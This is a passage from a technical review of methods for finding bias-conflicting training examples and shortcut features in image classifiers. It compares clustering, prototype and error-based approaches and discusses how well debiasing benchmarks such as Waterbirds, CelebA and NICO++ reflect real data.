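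3. Reassign every image to the nearest of its own class's new prototypes, then recompute those prototypes from their new members.

The procedure assumes that a waterbird mistaken for a landbird shares a spurious feature with the landbirds. Stage 3 is needed because stage 2 will classify some conflicting images correctly, and reassignment can move them to the minority group.

Zohrabi and colleagues built this method to detect out-of-distribution inputs, not to flag training data. A classifier trained on dogs on grass, foxes among autumn leaves and wolves in snow should treat a cat on grass as unfamiliar, but the grass brings the image's embedding close to the dog prototype. With separate prototypes for dogs on different backgrounds, the distance to the nearest prototype is a better test of whether an image shows a known animal. On average, the method improved AUROC, a standard measure of detection,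 by 4.7% over the next-best method.

The minority groups from stage 3 could still serve as flags. In the two-coordinate model with r = 0.95, B = 1.05 and noise of 0.5, the basic rule flags half of the conflicting images with a precision of about 93%. One round of reassignment without the scaling raises recall to about 96% and lowers precision to about 85%. Reassignment can't help if the basic rule flags nothing, because there is then no minority prototype to refine.

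### Distance to a single prototype

Both of these methods compare distances to several prototypes. A similar-looking score from data pruning, which discards training examples that add little, uses only the distance to the nearest prototype. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) embedded the ImageNet photographs with SwAV, a self-supervised encoder, and grouped them by k-means without labels. It measured each image's difficulty as its cosine distance to the nearest cluster centre and discarded the images with the lowest scores.

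Training on the hardest 80% of ImageNet, as ranked by this score, gave about the same accuracy as training on all of it. The score performed as well as the best label-based score until only 70–80% of the data remained. The number of clusters could be ten times higher or lower than the number of classes without affecting the result.

An image's distance from its cluster centre measures how unusual the image is. Sorscher and colleagues describe images near a centre as highly similar and redundant, and distant ones as idiosyncratic outliers. A waterbird in a forest might be an outlier, but so might a blurred or oddly cropped waterbird on a lake. The clusters also matched some ImageNet classes, such as snakes, much better than others, so a centre may not necessarily represent a class.

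They also tried a version with one prototype per class, which is closer to the prototype rule but still measures only an image's distance to its own prototype. If we add 100 noise coordinates with variance 1 to the earlier example (B = 1.5, r = 0.95) and use squared distances for simplicity, the shortcut adds about 8 to a conflicting image's squared distance from its own prototype. The noise adds about 100 to every image's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 14, so it largely hides the difference. The prototype rule avoids this because it subtracts one distance from another.

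Conflicting examples would be even harder to flag if they had their own centre. If k-means gives the waterbirds on land their own cluster, for example, they lie close to its centre and are treated as easy.

### Clusters within a class

The next group of methods divides each class into clusters, so waterbirds on land can form their own cluster without having to lie closer to the landbirds.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, an early example. The method trains an ordinary classifier, clusters the embeddings from its last hidden layer within each class, and uses the clusters in place of group labels in group DRO. This raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA.

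On these two datasets, however, GEORGE clustered a single number for each image instead of the full embedding. This number, called the loss component, is the embedding's position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues note that clustering it essentially picks out the images that the classifier got wrong or nearly wrong. GEORGE is therefore closer to the error-based methods than its description suggests, and its flags are similarly broad. In every run on Waterbirds, it found a cluster containing at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but the guaranteed precision of that cluster was only 19%.

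On CelebA, replacing the classifier's embeddings with those of BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, raised the precision of the best cluster for blond men from 14% to 93%, though recall fell from 88% to 68%. Worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% of group DRO with true labels. On the other three datasets, BiT embeddings did worse than the classifier's own.

Good clusters do not always lead to a better classifier. One of those datasets contains photographs of skin lesions, in which about half of the benign lesions appear beside a coloured patch and malignant ones generally do not. GEORGE separated benign images with and without patches almost perfectly, but its final model was no better on those without. Group DRO with the true group labels was no better on them either, so Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are simply harder to classify.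 The clusters were still informative, because in 70% of the runs they also split the images without patches by whether the lesion had needed a biopsy, which the group labels did not record.

### Which layer to cluster

GEORGE clusters embeddings from the last hidden layer, where the network has already combined its features to predict the label. Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasify*, argue for using an earlier layer. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise attributes such as hair colour in CelebA and tested how well a linear classifier could predict gender from each layer's embeddings. The classifier's accuracy generally fell with depth, so they cluster embeddings from the second of the network's four blocks.

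Debiasify uses clusters to train the model without flagging any examples. For each class, it trains the early layer so that all clusters have a similar distribution, and so that this distribution resembles that of the whole class in the last layer. If one cluster contains mostly men and another mostly women, this should remove the difference between them. The method doesn't require knowing which cluster is conflicting, but it also produces no list of images to inspect.

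The choice of layer mattered less than one would expect from the argument. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with the first block, 87.8% with the second and 86.4% with the third. Using true group labels instead of the clusters gave 88.3%.

These Waterbirds figures may not be comparable with those of most other papers. Bayasi and colleagues list the same results for the baseline and three competing methods as Seo, Lee and Han (2021), but *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* reports those results for the reverse task, in which the background is the label and the bird is the shortcut. Either Debiasify was also tested on the reverse task, or its comparison mixes the two tasks.

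### How many clusters?

Two clusters per class are enough when the shortcut is the largest source of variation within each class. Often something else, such as pose or lighting, varies more, and the clustering method divides the images by that instead. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones.

Their remedy has two stages. GEORGE first tries every number from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score. For one image the score is

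s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the image fits its cluster well. GEORGE then splits each cluster into five and keeps the pieces that score better than before and are not too small. It skips this second stage when it clusters only the loss component.

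The silhouette score measures how compact the clusters are, which is a poor indicator of whether they follow the shortcut. BiT embeddings had much lower silhouette scores than the classifier's embeddings on every dataset, so choosing by silhouette score would have rejected them on CelebA, where they worked far better.

Too many clusters can also lower worst-group accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues tested this on a task that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with very few eights in the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 95.0% with two clusters per class, 96.3% with five, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100. As the number grows, the clusters become fragments with no clear meaning.

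Seo and colleagues use eight clusters throughout and report that accuracy on CelebA levels off at four. Debiasify adds clusters until the average variance within clusters falls below a chosen limit. This gave eight clusters for CelebA and Waterbirds, but the researchers tuned the limit separately for each dataset. The best number also varied with the task. For recognising double chins in CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.1% with two clusters to 83.1% with 16, whereas on Waterbirds it peaked at eight.

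### Which cluster is the conflicting one?

After a method divides a class into clusters, it needs a rule for which one to flag. The obvious choice is the smaller cluster, since bias-conflicting examples are rare. This works for both classes in Waterbirds.

Flagging the smaller cluster in each class can fail on CelebA, even if the clustering separates men from women perfectly. Among blond people, the smaller cluster would contain the 1,387 men, who are conflicting. Among the others, it would contain 66,874 men, who are aligned. Flagging both clusters would give a precision of 2%, and better clustering only makes the rule flag the wrong people more reliably. Real clusters can come close to this separation. The BiT clusters told men from women in the non-blond class with about 95% accuracy.

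Seo and colleagues address the problem by combining size with loss. They cluster the embeddings of a fully trained classifier within each class and call each cluster a pseudo-attribute, a stand-in for the missing record of the shortcut. While a second network trains, every image in cluster k gets the weight

ωₖ = average loss in cluster k / number of images in cluster k

A cluster of 200 images with an average loss of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.0025 per image. Another cluster of 200 images with an average loss of 0.02 gets only 0.0001, because the network already handles it well. A small cluster can consist mostly of aligned images, and its low loss then keeps its weight down.

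In an experiment on CelebA with hair colour as the label, the researchers tested the two parts of the formula separately:

| Weighting | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0 |
| Loss only | 57.4 |
| Size only | 76.6 |
| Loss and size | 82.5 |

Weighting by cluster size helped more than weighting by loss here. Size weighting can help despite the problem with the smaller cluster because it doesn't pick one cluster in each class. The two nearly equal halves of the non-blond class would get nearly equal weights, both far lower than the weight for blond men. On Waterbirds, the full formula gave a smaller gain, from 62.4% to 71.4%, while group DRO reached 80.8%.

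### Amplifying the shortcut before clustering

In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues first make the network that supplies the embeddings more biased, so that the conflicting images separate more clearly. They do this with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes the network towards simple solutions. They try several strengths and choose the one at which the probability of the correct label varies most within each class, since a biased network should give that label a high probability for aligned images and a low one for conflicting images.

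FACTS then fits a mixture model to each class in a validation set. This divides the images into 36 overlapping groups, called slices, based on the biased network's outputs and on CLIP embeddings. FACTS ranks the slices by the network's accuracy on them and shows the least accurate ones to a person. The ranking does not depend on slice size, and a class without conflicting images need not produce any suspicious slices.

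The hardest test uses NICO++, photographs of six classes of object in six contexts, such as grass, rock and water. Each class appears mainly in one context, so its images in the other five contexts form five conflicting groups. Yenamandra and colleagues measure precision at 10: for each true conflicting group, they find the slice that matches it best and count how many of the slice's ten most typical images belong to the group.

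When 95% of each context's images were in one class, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino, an earlier mixture-model method, scored 0.27. The two methods tied on Waterbirds at 1.0 and on CelebA at 0.9. The measure is generous because it uses the true records to pick the best of many slices, while a person without those records would have to find that slice by looking through them all.

Most of the gain came from the biased network. Its outputs alone gave a precision of 0.58, compared with 0.38 for CLIP embeddings alone. General-purpose embeddings presumably also group images by many features unrelated to the shortcut.

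FACTS does less well when every image is scored individually. Before any clustering, it can rank the training images by the probability the biased network assigns to the correct label, lowest first. On the same version of NICO++, this ranking had an average precision of 0.31, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary network and 0.06 for a random order. FACTS can therefore find good examples of most conflicting groups, but it does not come close to identifying all their members.

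### Splitting by errors instead of clusters

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) finds groups within each class without clustering. The method trains a classifier, then divides each class into an easy branch, for images the classifier gets right, and a hard branch, for those it gets wrong. It then retrains the network to predict both class and branch, and can repeat the split to build a deeper tree. The finished model assigns each new image to a class and a branch, so it also indicates whether the image resembles the exceptions.

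They prove how many of the first classifier's errors are conflicting. If the classifier follows the shortcut except in a share ε of cases, and a share ρ of the images is aligned, then

precision = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the precision is 72%. At ε = 0.08, it falls to 38%. Precision is this sensitive to ε because aligned images greatly outnumber bias-conflicting ones.

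The measured branches are closer to the lower figure. On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. The easy branches kept 92.3% of the aligned landbirds and 89.5% of the aligned waterbirds. Applying these rates to the training counts gives a recall of about 80%. Precision would be about 34% if all the other aligned images went to the hard branch of their own class. The same calculation for blond people in CelebA gives a recall of 73% and a precision of about 15%, almost the same as that of GEORGE's original cluster.

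The final models still performed much better than GEORGE's, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. Like the prototype rule, the split depends on a strong shortcut. Garg and colleagues note that it fails to isolate the minority if the minority's features are easy to learn, and that in a very unbalanced dataset, even a small error rate in a large, easy group can produce more errors than there are true exceptions.

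## How do biases in ordinary data differ from those in the benchmarks?

Every image in Waterbirds has a background that strongly predicts its label, because the dataset's makers arranged it that way. In ordinary data, a shortcut may be weaker or occur in only a few images. Kuang and colleagues devised measures of how strong and how common a bias is. They found that biases in ordinary datasets are weaker and rarer than those in the benchmarks, and that error-based methods can do more harm than good under these conditions.

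### Magnitude and prevalence

The magnitude of a bias belongs to one value of the spurious feature, such as a water background. It compares how common each label is in the whole dataset with how common it is among the examples that have this value:

magnitude of a = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / P(y | a) )

The sum, taken over all labels y, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The magnitude is zero if knowing the feature doesn't change the probability of any label.

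In the Waterbirds training set, 76.8% of all images show landbirds, but only 14.8% of the images with a water background do. The magnitude of "water" is therefore

0.768 · log(0.768 / 0.148) + 0.232 · log(0.232 / 0.852) = 0.96

The same calculation for the other background and for CelebA, using the group counts given earlier, yields these values:

| Feature value | Share of images | Commoner label, overall | Commoner label, given the feature | Magnitude (nats) |
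|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: water | 25.9% | 76.8% landbirds | 14.8% | 0.96 |
| Waterbirds: land | 74.1% | 76.8% landbirds | 98.4% | 0.43 |
| CelebA: man | 41.9% | 85.1% not blond | 98.0% | 0.18 |
| CelebA: woman | 58.1% | 85.1% not blond | 75.8% | 0.03 |

Guessing "landbird" for every land background would be right 98.4% of the time, while guessing "waterbird" for every water background would be right only 85.2% of the time. Land still has less than half the magnitude of water because most of the birds are landbirds anyway, so a land background changes the probability of each bird type less than a water background does.

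Kuang and colleagues reject several simpler measures. The probability of a label given the feature can be high even when the two are unrelated, if most of the dataset has that label. Nam and colleagues used conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the feature is known. But a feature that changed the split of labels from 80:20 to 20:80 would leave the entropy unchanged, although its magnitude by Kuang and colleagues' measure would be 0.83.

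The prevalence of a bias is the share of examples that carry a feature value whose magnitude exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1 nats, both Waterbirds backgrounds exceed it, so the prevalence is 1. In CelebA, only "man" exceeds it, and the prevalence is 0.42. The remaining 94,509 images, all of women, are bias-neutral.

By this measure, the blond men in CelebA are conflicting, the other men are aligned, and the women are neither. With a threshold of 0.02 nats, however, "woman" would also count as a biased feature, and the non-blond women would become conflicting.

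Kuang and colleagues report a prevalence of 1 for all the existing benchmarks they measured, but much lower prevalences, again at a threshold of 0.1, for two datasets with known social biases. The prevalence is 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men. COMPAS contains the scores that a commercial algorithm gave to convicted offenders for their risk of reoffending, and its prevalence is 0.15 with race as the spurious feature.

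These are only a few datasets, and the result can change with the choice of label. When Kuang and colleagues used heavy make-up as the label in CelebA, with gender still the shortcut, they saw the same pattern as in the benchmarks. Prevalence is therefore a property of a label and a feature together, and one dataset can contain both kinds of bias.

### Why high prevalence is unusual

Kuang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect low prevalence. They show that in the simplest case, where the label and the spurious feature each have two values, both feature values can be strongly biased only under two conditions.

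One condition is that the feature must be about as common as the label it predicts. CelebA doesn't meet this condition, because it has 94,509 women but only 24,267 blond people, so at most 26% of the women could be blond. Even if every blond person were a woman, the magnitude of "woman" would be only 0.034.

The other condition is that the label and the feature each divide the data fairly evenly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a sick patient, 50 contain a metal token, and 45 have both. The token has a magnitude of 1.99, so it is a very strong shortcut. The absence of a token has a magnitude of only 0.07, because 95% of the patients are healthy anyway. The prevalence is 0.05, because the data contain 45 aligned scans, five conflicting ones (healthy patients with a token) and 950 neutral ones.

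Now suppose that 500 patients are sick, 500 scans have a token and 450 have both. The token still matches the diagnosis 90% of the time, but now both its presence and its absence have a magnitude of 0.51, and the prevalence is 1. Benchmarks usually resemble this second dataset. Many real tasks involve a rare disease or object and are closer to the first.

### Error-based methods on weaker and rarer biases

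To test whether this matters, Kuang and colleagues made several versions of Colored MNIST and trained an ordinary network and *Learning from Failure* on each. The table gives percent accuracy on conflicting test images, except in the last row, where no image is conflicting and accuracy is averaged over all test images. The last column shows results for their proposed repair.

| Training data | ERM | *Learning from Failure* | With the repair |
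|---|---|---|---|
| Ten colours, each matches its digit 98% of the time | 48.5 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Only one colour is biased, and it matches 98% of the time | 85.2 | 58.0 | 90.5 |
| Ten colours, each matches its digit 50% of the time | 91.1 | 68.4 | 91.0 |
| Colour and digit are unrelated | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |

*Learning from Failure* improves accuracy in the first row, the usual benchmark, but lowers it by more than 20 points in each of the others. Three related methods also did worse than ERM in all three of those settings, both here and on Corrupted CIFAR-10. ERM needs less correction in these settings because its accuracy on conflicting images is already 85% or more when the colour bias is weak or confined to one colour.

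The last row is the most worrying because someone with a new dataset usually doesn't know which row applies. *Just Train Twice* caused similar but smaller harm on Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' bird dataset, which has no known shortcut.

The paper's names for these versions fit its own definitions poorly. It describes the third row as low in both magnitude and prevalence, but a colour that matches its digit half the time in a ten-class task has a magnitude of 0.37, so the prevalence is 1 at a threshold of 0.1. In the second row, if all colours are equally common, even the nine "neutral" colours have a magnitude of about 0.29, because the digit that goes with the biased colour almost never appears in them. A threshold of 1 nat would make the names correct, but then Waterbirds would have no biased feature. Whatever the names, the second row limits a strong correlation to one colour, and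 the third weakens the correlation for every colour.

### How neutral examples mislead the biased network

*Learning from Failure* gives extra weight to images on which a deliberately biased network has a high loss. That network can fit nearly all the images by colour alone when ten colours each match their digit 98% of the time. If only one colour is biased, colour is a poor predictor of the digit in most of the images, so the network has to learn the digits to fit them.

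The first network's loss on the neutral images falls, so the second network gives them little weight. They should get more, because they have no shortcut to interfere with learning the digits. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and confirmed that the method gives neutral images little weight. In the one-colour version, accuracy on neutral test images was 90.3% with ERM and 63.7% with *Learning from Failure*.

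A biased network that has learned the digits can also classify some of the conflicting images correctly, so their loss stands out less.

Neutral images can't explain the result for the version in which every colour matches half the time, because the paper counts every image there as either aligned or conflicting. Presumably the biased network learns the digits there too, since colour misleads it on half the images. In another experiment, the accuracy of *Learning from Failure* generally rose as the researchers raised the number of biased colours from one to ten, which is consistent with this explanation.

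### Destroying the core feature

Debias in Destruction (DiD) fixes this by keeping the biased network from learning the core feature. For digits, it cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which makes the digit unreadable but preserves the colour. Only the biased network trains on the shuffled images. In the one-colour version, this brought accuracy on neutral images back up to 89.0%.

DiD requires no knowledge of the shortcut, but its user has to know what the core feature is and how to destroy it without destroying the shortcut. Shuffling patches removes shape, but the core feature for hair colour in CelebA is colour, so Kuang and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale instead. For text, they shuffled the words, which garbles the meaning of a sentence but keeps the individual words that act as shortcuts.

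The repair is much less effective on photographs of objects. On an unbiased version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, ERM reached 67.9% accuracy, *Learning from Failure* 52.0% and the repaired method 57.3%, so the repair recovered only a third of the lost accuracy. Kuang and colleagues suggest that patch shuffling removes an object's shape but leaves its texture and colour, and that the biased network can still learn the class from these.

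The result also depends on patch size. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with one biased type of corruption, *Learning from Failure* had an average accuracy of 54.2%. A patch size of 8 raised this to 63.1%, but no other setting tested, including smaller and larger patches, got above 55.8%. All of these results were below the 65.1% that ERM reached without any debiasing.

On datasets with natural correlations, the picture is more mixed than on the coloured digits. These experiments used *Just Train Twice*, and the table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

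| Dataset | ERM | *Just Train Twice* | With the repair | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 45.6 | 73.1 | 81.6 | 91.5 |
| CivilComments | 50.9 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.2 |
| MultiNLI | 76.4 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 78.7 |

*Just Train Twice* did worse than ERM only on MultiNLI, where the repair didn't quite make up the difference. On CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 27.6 points even though more than half of the images are neutral by the calculation above. But average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 80.5%, or to 86.9% with the repair. So an error-based method can still help the worst group when prevalence is low, but the low prevalence may cause a large loss of accuracy on the other groups.

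These experiments all test methods that rely on a classifier's errors or losses, so they don't show that flags from self-supervised embeddings, prototypes or clusters fail in the same way. Some might, because the prototype rule needs a more prominent shortcut when the correlation is weaker. uLA also treats a linear probe's predictions as a record of the shortcut, so it would go wrong if the probe recognised neutral images by their core feature. But a prototype can't adapt to individual examples as the biased network does, and the results on the coloured digits don't show how much that would help.

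### Do the benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Kuang and colleagues ask whether benchmarks resemble ordinary data. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examines whether they are useful for comparing methods. It starts from published results for 22 methods and finds that comparisons of methods differ between benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++.

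They propose that a valid benchmark should pass three tests:

- ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should agree with other benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty, and agree less with those that don't.

The third test needs a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut. Bell and colleagues train one network with ERM and another with weights that give each group the same total influence. They then compare the two on the test group where performance is worst:

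K = log( probability of the correct labels under the reweighted network / the same probability under the ERM network )

K is high when discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. If K is near zero, the group is either hard for some other reason or not especially hard.

The next table gives K and the results of the three tests for several benchmarks. The first test uses the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, and the second uses the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods, both in percentage points. The third test's score is higher when agreement with other benchmarks declines more steeply as the difference in K grows.

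| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

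ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs whose backgrounds correlate with their classes, fails all three tests. MultiNLI fails the third. Bell and colleagues point out that its makers never meant it as a test of spurious correlations, so the fault lies with those who adopted it as one.

Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a control. Its spurious feature is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A linear classifier on pretrained embeddings could not predict this better than chance, so the dataset has no usable shortcut. They judged that it still passes the first two tests. Uneven accuracy across groups is therefore not enough to show that a shortcut is the cause, and the verdict depends mostly on the third test, which fits a line through a few benchmarks.

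### Why the rankings differ

Bell and colleagues explain the disagreement by arguing that the benchmarks pose different problems. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which means that reweighting made the correct labels in its worst group less probable. Even the best method reached only 37.8% on that group. A method that removes shortcuts well has little advantage on such a dataset, because most of the difficulty comes from something else.

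Some of the disagreement may also be noise. DFR scores highest on Waterbirds in the published results, but Bell and colleagues found LISA to be the best in their own evaluation, which followed the same procedure.

K and magnitude can also rank datasets differently. CelebA has a much lower magnitude and prevalence than Waterbirds but a higher K. One reason is that K depends only on the worst group, while magnitude also depends on how common the labels are overall. In CelebA, 2.0% of men are blond, and in Waterbirds, 1.6% of land images show waterbirds, so the shortcut misleads a network to a similar degree for these two groups.

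The other reason is that magnitude is computed from counts alone. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise but kept the original background labels, the magnitude of "water" would still be 0.96, although no network could use it. In a similar experiment by Bell and colleagues, K fell as they added noise to the backgrounds and rose as they added noise to the birds, while mutual information, which is also based on counts, stayed the same. A bias that is weak by Kuang and colleagues' measure can therefore still do damage if the network can easily extract the spurious feature but not the core feature.

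For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend computing K, finding the benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best there. They compared this with using the method that did best on average, over either all benchmarks or only the valid ones. Their approach gave the best result on five of eight datasets, including one tie. But it never beat the next-best choice by more than 1.1 points, and on MetaShift it was 7.7 points behind.

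The recipe doesn't work when group labels are missing, because K requires a group label for every training image and the researchers chose every model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which also requires group labels. They list benchmarks without group labels as an open problem. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, whatever its score, because it treats gender as a binary attribute that an annotator can judge from a face.

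Rankings of other choices can also reverse between datasets. In *SAGE* (2026), the kind of validation set that worked best on Waterbirds did not work best on CelebA or MetaShift.

### Later work

Researchers in domain generalisation, which studies models on data from new sources, have had a similar argument about their benchmarks. On many of these, ERM often has the highest accuracy on the new data, and models that do better on familiar data also do better on the new data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes this pattern to the datasets, which don't contain the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. The paper therefore rejects the conclusion that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice.

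*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes the problem to averaging accuracy over all the examples. Its method searches the new data for subsets in which higher accuracy on familiar data no longer goes with higher accuracy on new data. It finds such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and the examples within a subset have recognisable content in common. This is consistent with a strong bias with low prevalence. In the example of the 1,000 X-rays, a classifier that misjudged all five healthy patients with a token would lose only half a percentage point of average accuracy.

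Ordinary data can also contain many shortcuts at once. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues observe in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* that debiasing research concentrates on the most prominent feature, such as the colour of a digit, while real datasets often contain many correlated features. Magnitude and prevalence describe one spurious feature at a time, so an image that is neutral for one shortcut may conflict with another. *BAdd* (2025) reports that existing methods perform very well on simple datasets but poorly when several attributes are biased.

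Researchers can also build a benchmark from mistakes that a model already makes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues did this for models that answer questions about images. They collected GPT-4o's errors on existing sets of real-world questions, then people and models picked out the errors that involved a spurious correlation. Nobody has to choose a shortcut or set its strength in advance, but the benchmark contains only shortcuts that misled the model whose errors were collected.

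## How accurate are the flags on realistic data?

Checking a detector's flags requires knowing the shortcut's true value for every training image, which ordinary datasets rarely record. Direct measurements on photographs are therefore scarce, and most come from CelebA, whose makers recorded gender and 39 other attributes for each face. Even for CelebA, papers don't always report both precision and recall; Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, for example, report only recall.

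### Precision and recall on CelebA

The table collects results that include both figures, in percent:

| Study | Images to find | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Conflicting faces in Biased CelebA | 79.1 | 50.0 |
| Park and colleagues | Conflicting faces, with heavy makeup as the label | 55.3 | 32.5 |
| Sohoni and colleagues, classifier's embeddings | Blond men | 14 | 88 |
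| Sohoni and colleagues, BiT embeddings | Blond men | 93 | 68 |
| Garg and colleagues | Blond men | about 15 | 73 |

The methods can't be ranked from these results because the tasks differ. The best row also depends on hindsight, since Sohoni and colleagues used the true records to choose the cluster that best matched the blond men. Blond men make up 5.7% of the blond people in the training set, so the flags with 14% and 15% precision are only about two and a half times as precise as picking blond people at random.

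Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, report that their method GIC finds more than 80% of the minority examples on CelebA and more than 60% on Waterbirds. GIC uses a second, "comparison" dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions. It trains a classifier on embeddings to predict a stand-in s for the missing record of the shortcut, by minimising

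H(y, s) − γ · KL( P(y | s) in the training data ‖ P(y | s) in the comparison data )

The first term is the cross-entropy between s and the label y, which is small when s predicts the label well. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight γ, which is large when the same value of s goes with different labels in the two datasets. The two datasets thus serve as the recorded environments, and the second term pushes s towards the spurious feature.

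The main experiments used the validation sets for comparison. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, which makes its contrast with the training data unusually strong. Han and Zou also used validation group labels to decide when to stop training. Recall might be lower without these advantages.

The final accuracy also depended on the training method, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. With GIC's flags, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 82.1% with group DRO and 89.4% with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images. A method that used Mixup with the true group labels scored 89.3%.

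### Clustering what the classifier relied on

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried to recover group labels under much harder conditions, with small datasets and very few conflicting images. They used a method called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the biased data.
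2. Compute an attribution map for each image, which scores how much each pixel, or each unit in a chosen layer, contributed to the classifier's output.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and use the eigenvectors of the resulting network of links to turn each map into a short vector.
4. Divide these vectors into clusters.
5. Look at the images in each cluster and decide whether the classifier used the core feature or a shortcut.

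The attribution maps come from a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the classifier's output and traces it back one layer at a time. A unit with relevance R passes it to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions z:

Rⱼ = R · zⱼ / Σ z

The similarity of two maps hᵢ and hⱼ is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

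The five datasets range from artificial squares to medical images:

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark added to every photograph |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue or breast cancer metastasis | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
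| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle, judged by its layers of cells | Size of the follicle |

Delzer and Bender made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 1,000 images per version (800 for training and 200 for validation). In the symmetric version, 2% of each class is bias-conflicting, which leaves eight conflicting images per class for training and two for validation. In the asymmetric version, only one class is skewed this way, and the other is split evenly between the two values of the shortcut. They left the follicle dataset unchanged because it was too small to resample. It has 1,507 images, of which 18% are conflicting.

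### How well SpRAy recovered the groups

SpRAy gave usable labels in five of these nine settings. The study's text lists symmetric CelebA Smiling as a failure, but the tables include results for that version and none for the asymmetric one, so the text is probably wrong.

The study reports how many images SpRAy put in each group and what share of them belonged there. The precision and recall for bias-conflicting images follow from these figures:

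| Setting | Conflicting images | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 20 | 21 | 19 | 90 | 95 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 | 100 | 90 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 20 | 42 | 13 | 31 | 65 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 | 82 | 90 |
| Follicles | 239 | 237 | 162 | 68 | 68 |

The follicle result is the most relevant to ordinary data, because nobody added the shortcut or adjusted its strength. Random flagging would have a precision of 18%, so SpRAy did much better than chance. But the group sizes behind this row don't match the study's description of the dataset. For example, they include 660 large growing follicles, while the description mentions only 459.

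The Camelyon17 flags look good, but they cover only the cancer images. SpRAy assigned the right hospital to only about 67% of the healthy images, which were split evenly between the two hospitals. In the symmetric version, SpRAy found eight of the ten conflicting cancer images, with three false flags, but gave no usable labels for the healthy class.

All these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the vectors in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand, after trying many layers and settings. An intermediate layer worked better for the squares, and one of the last layers usually worked better for the other datasets. Clear attribution maps did not reliably lead to good clusters, so they couldn't be used to choose the settings. Only the squares consistently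 gave accurate labels, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have repeated their other successes.

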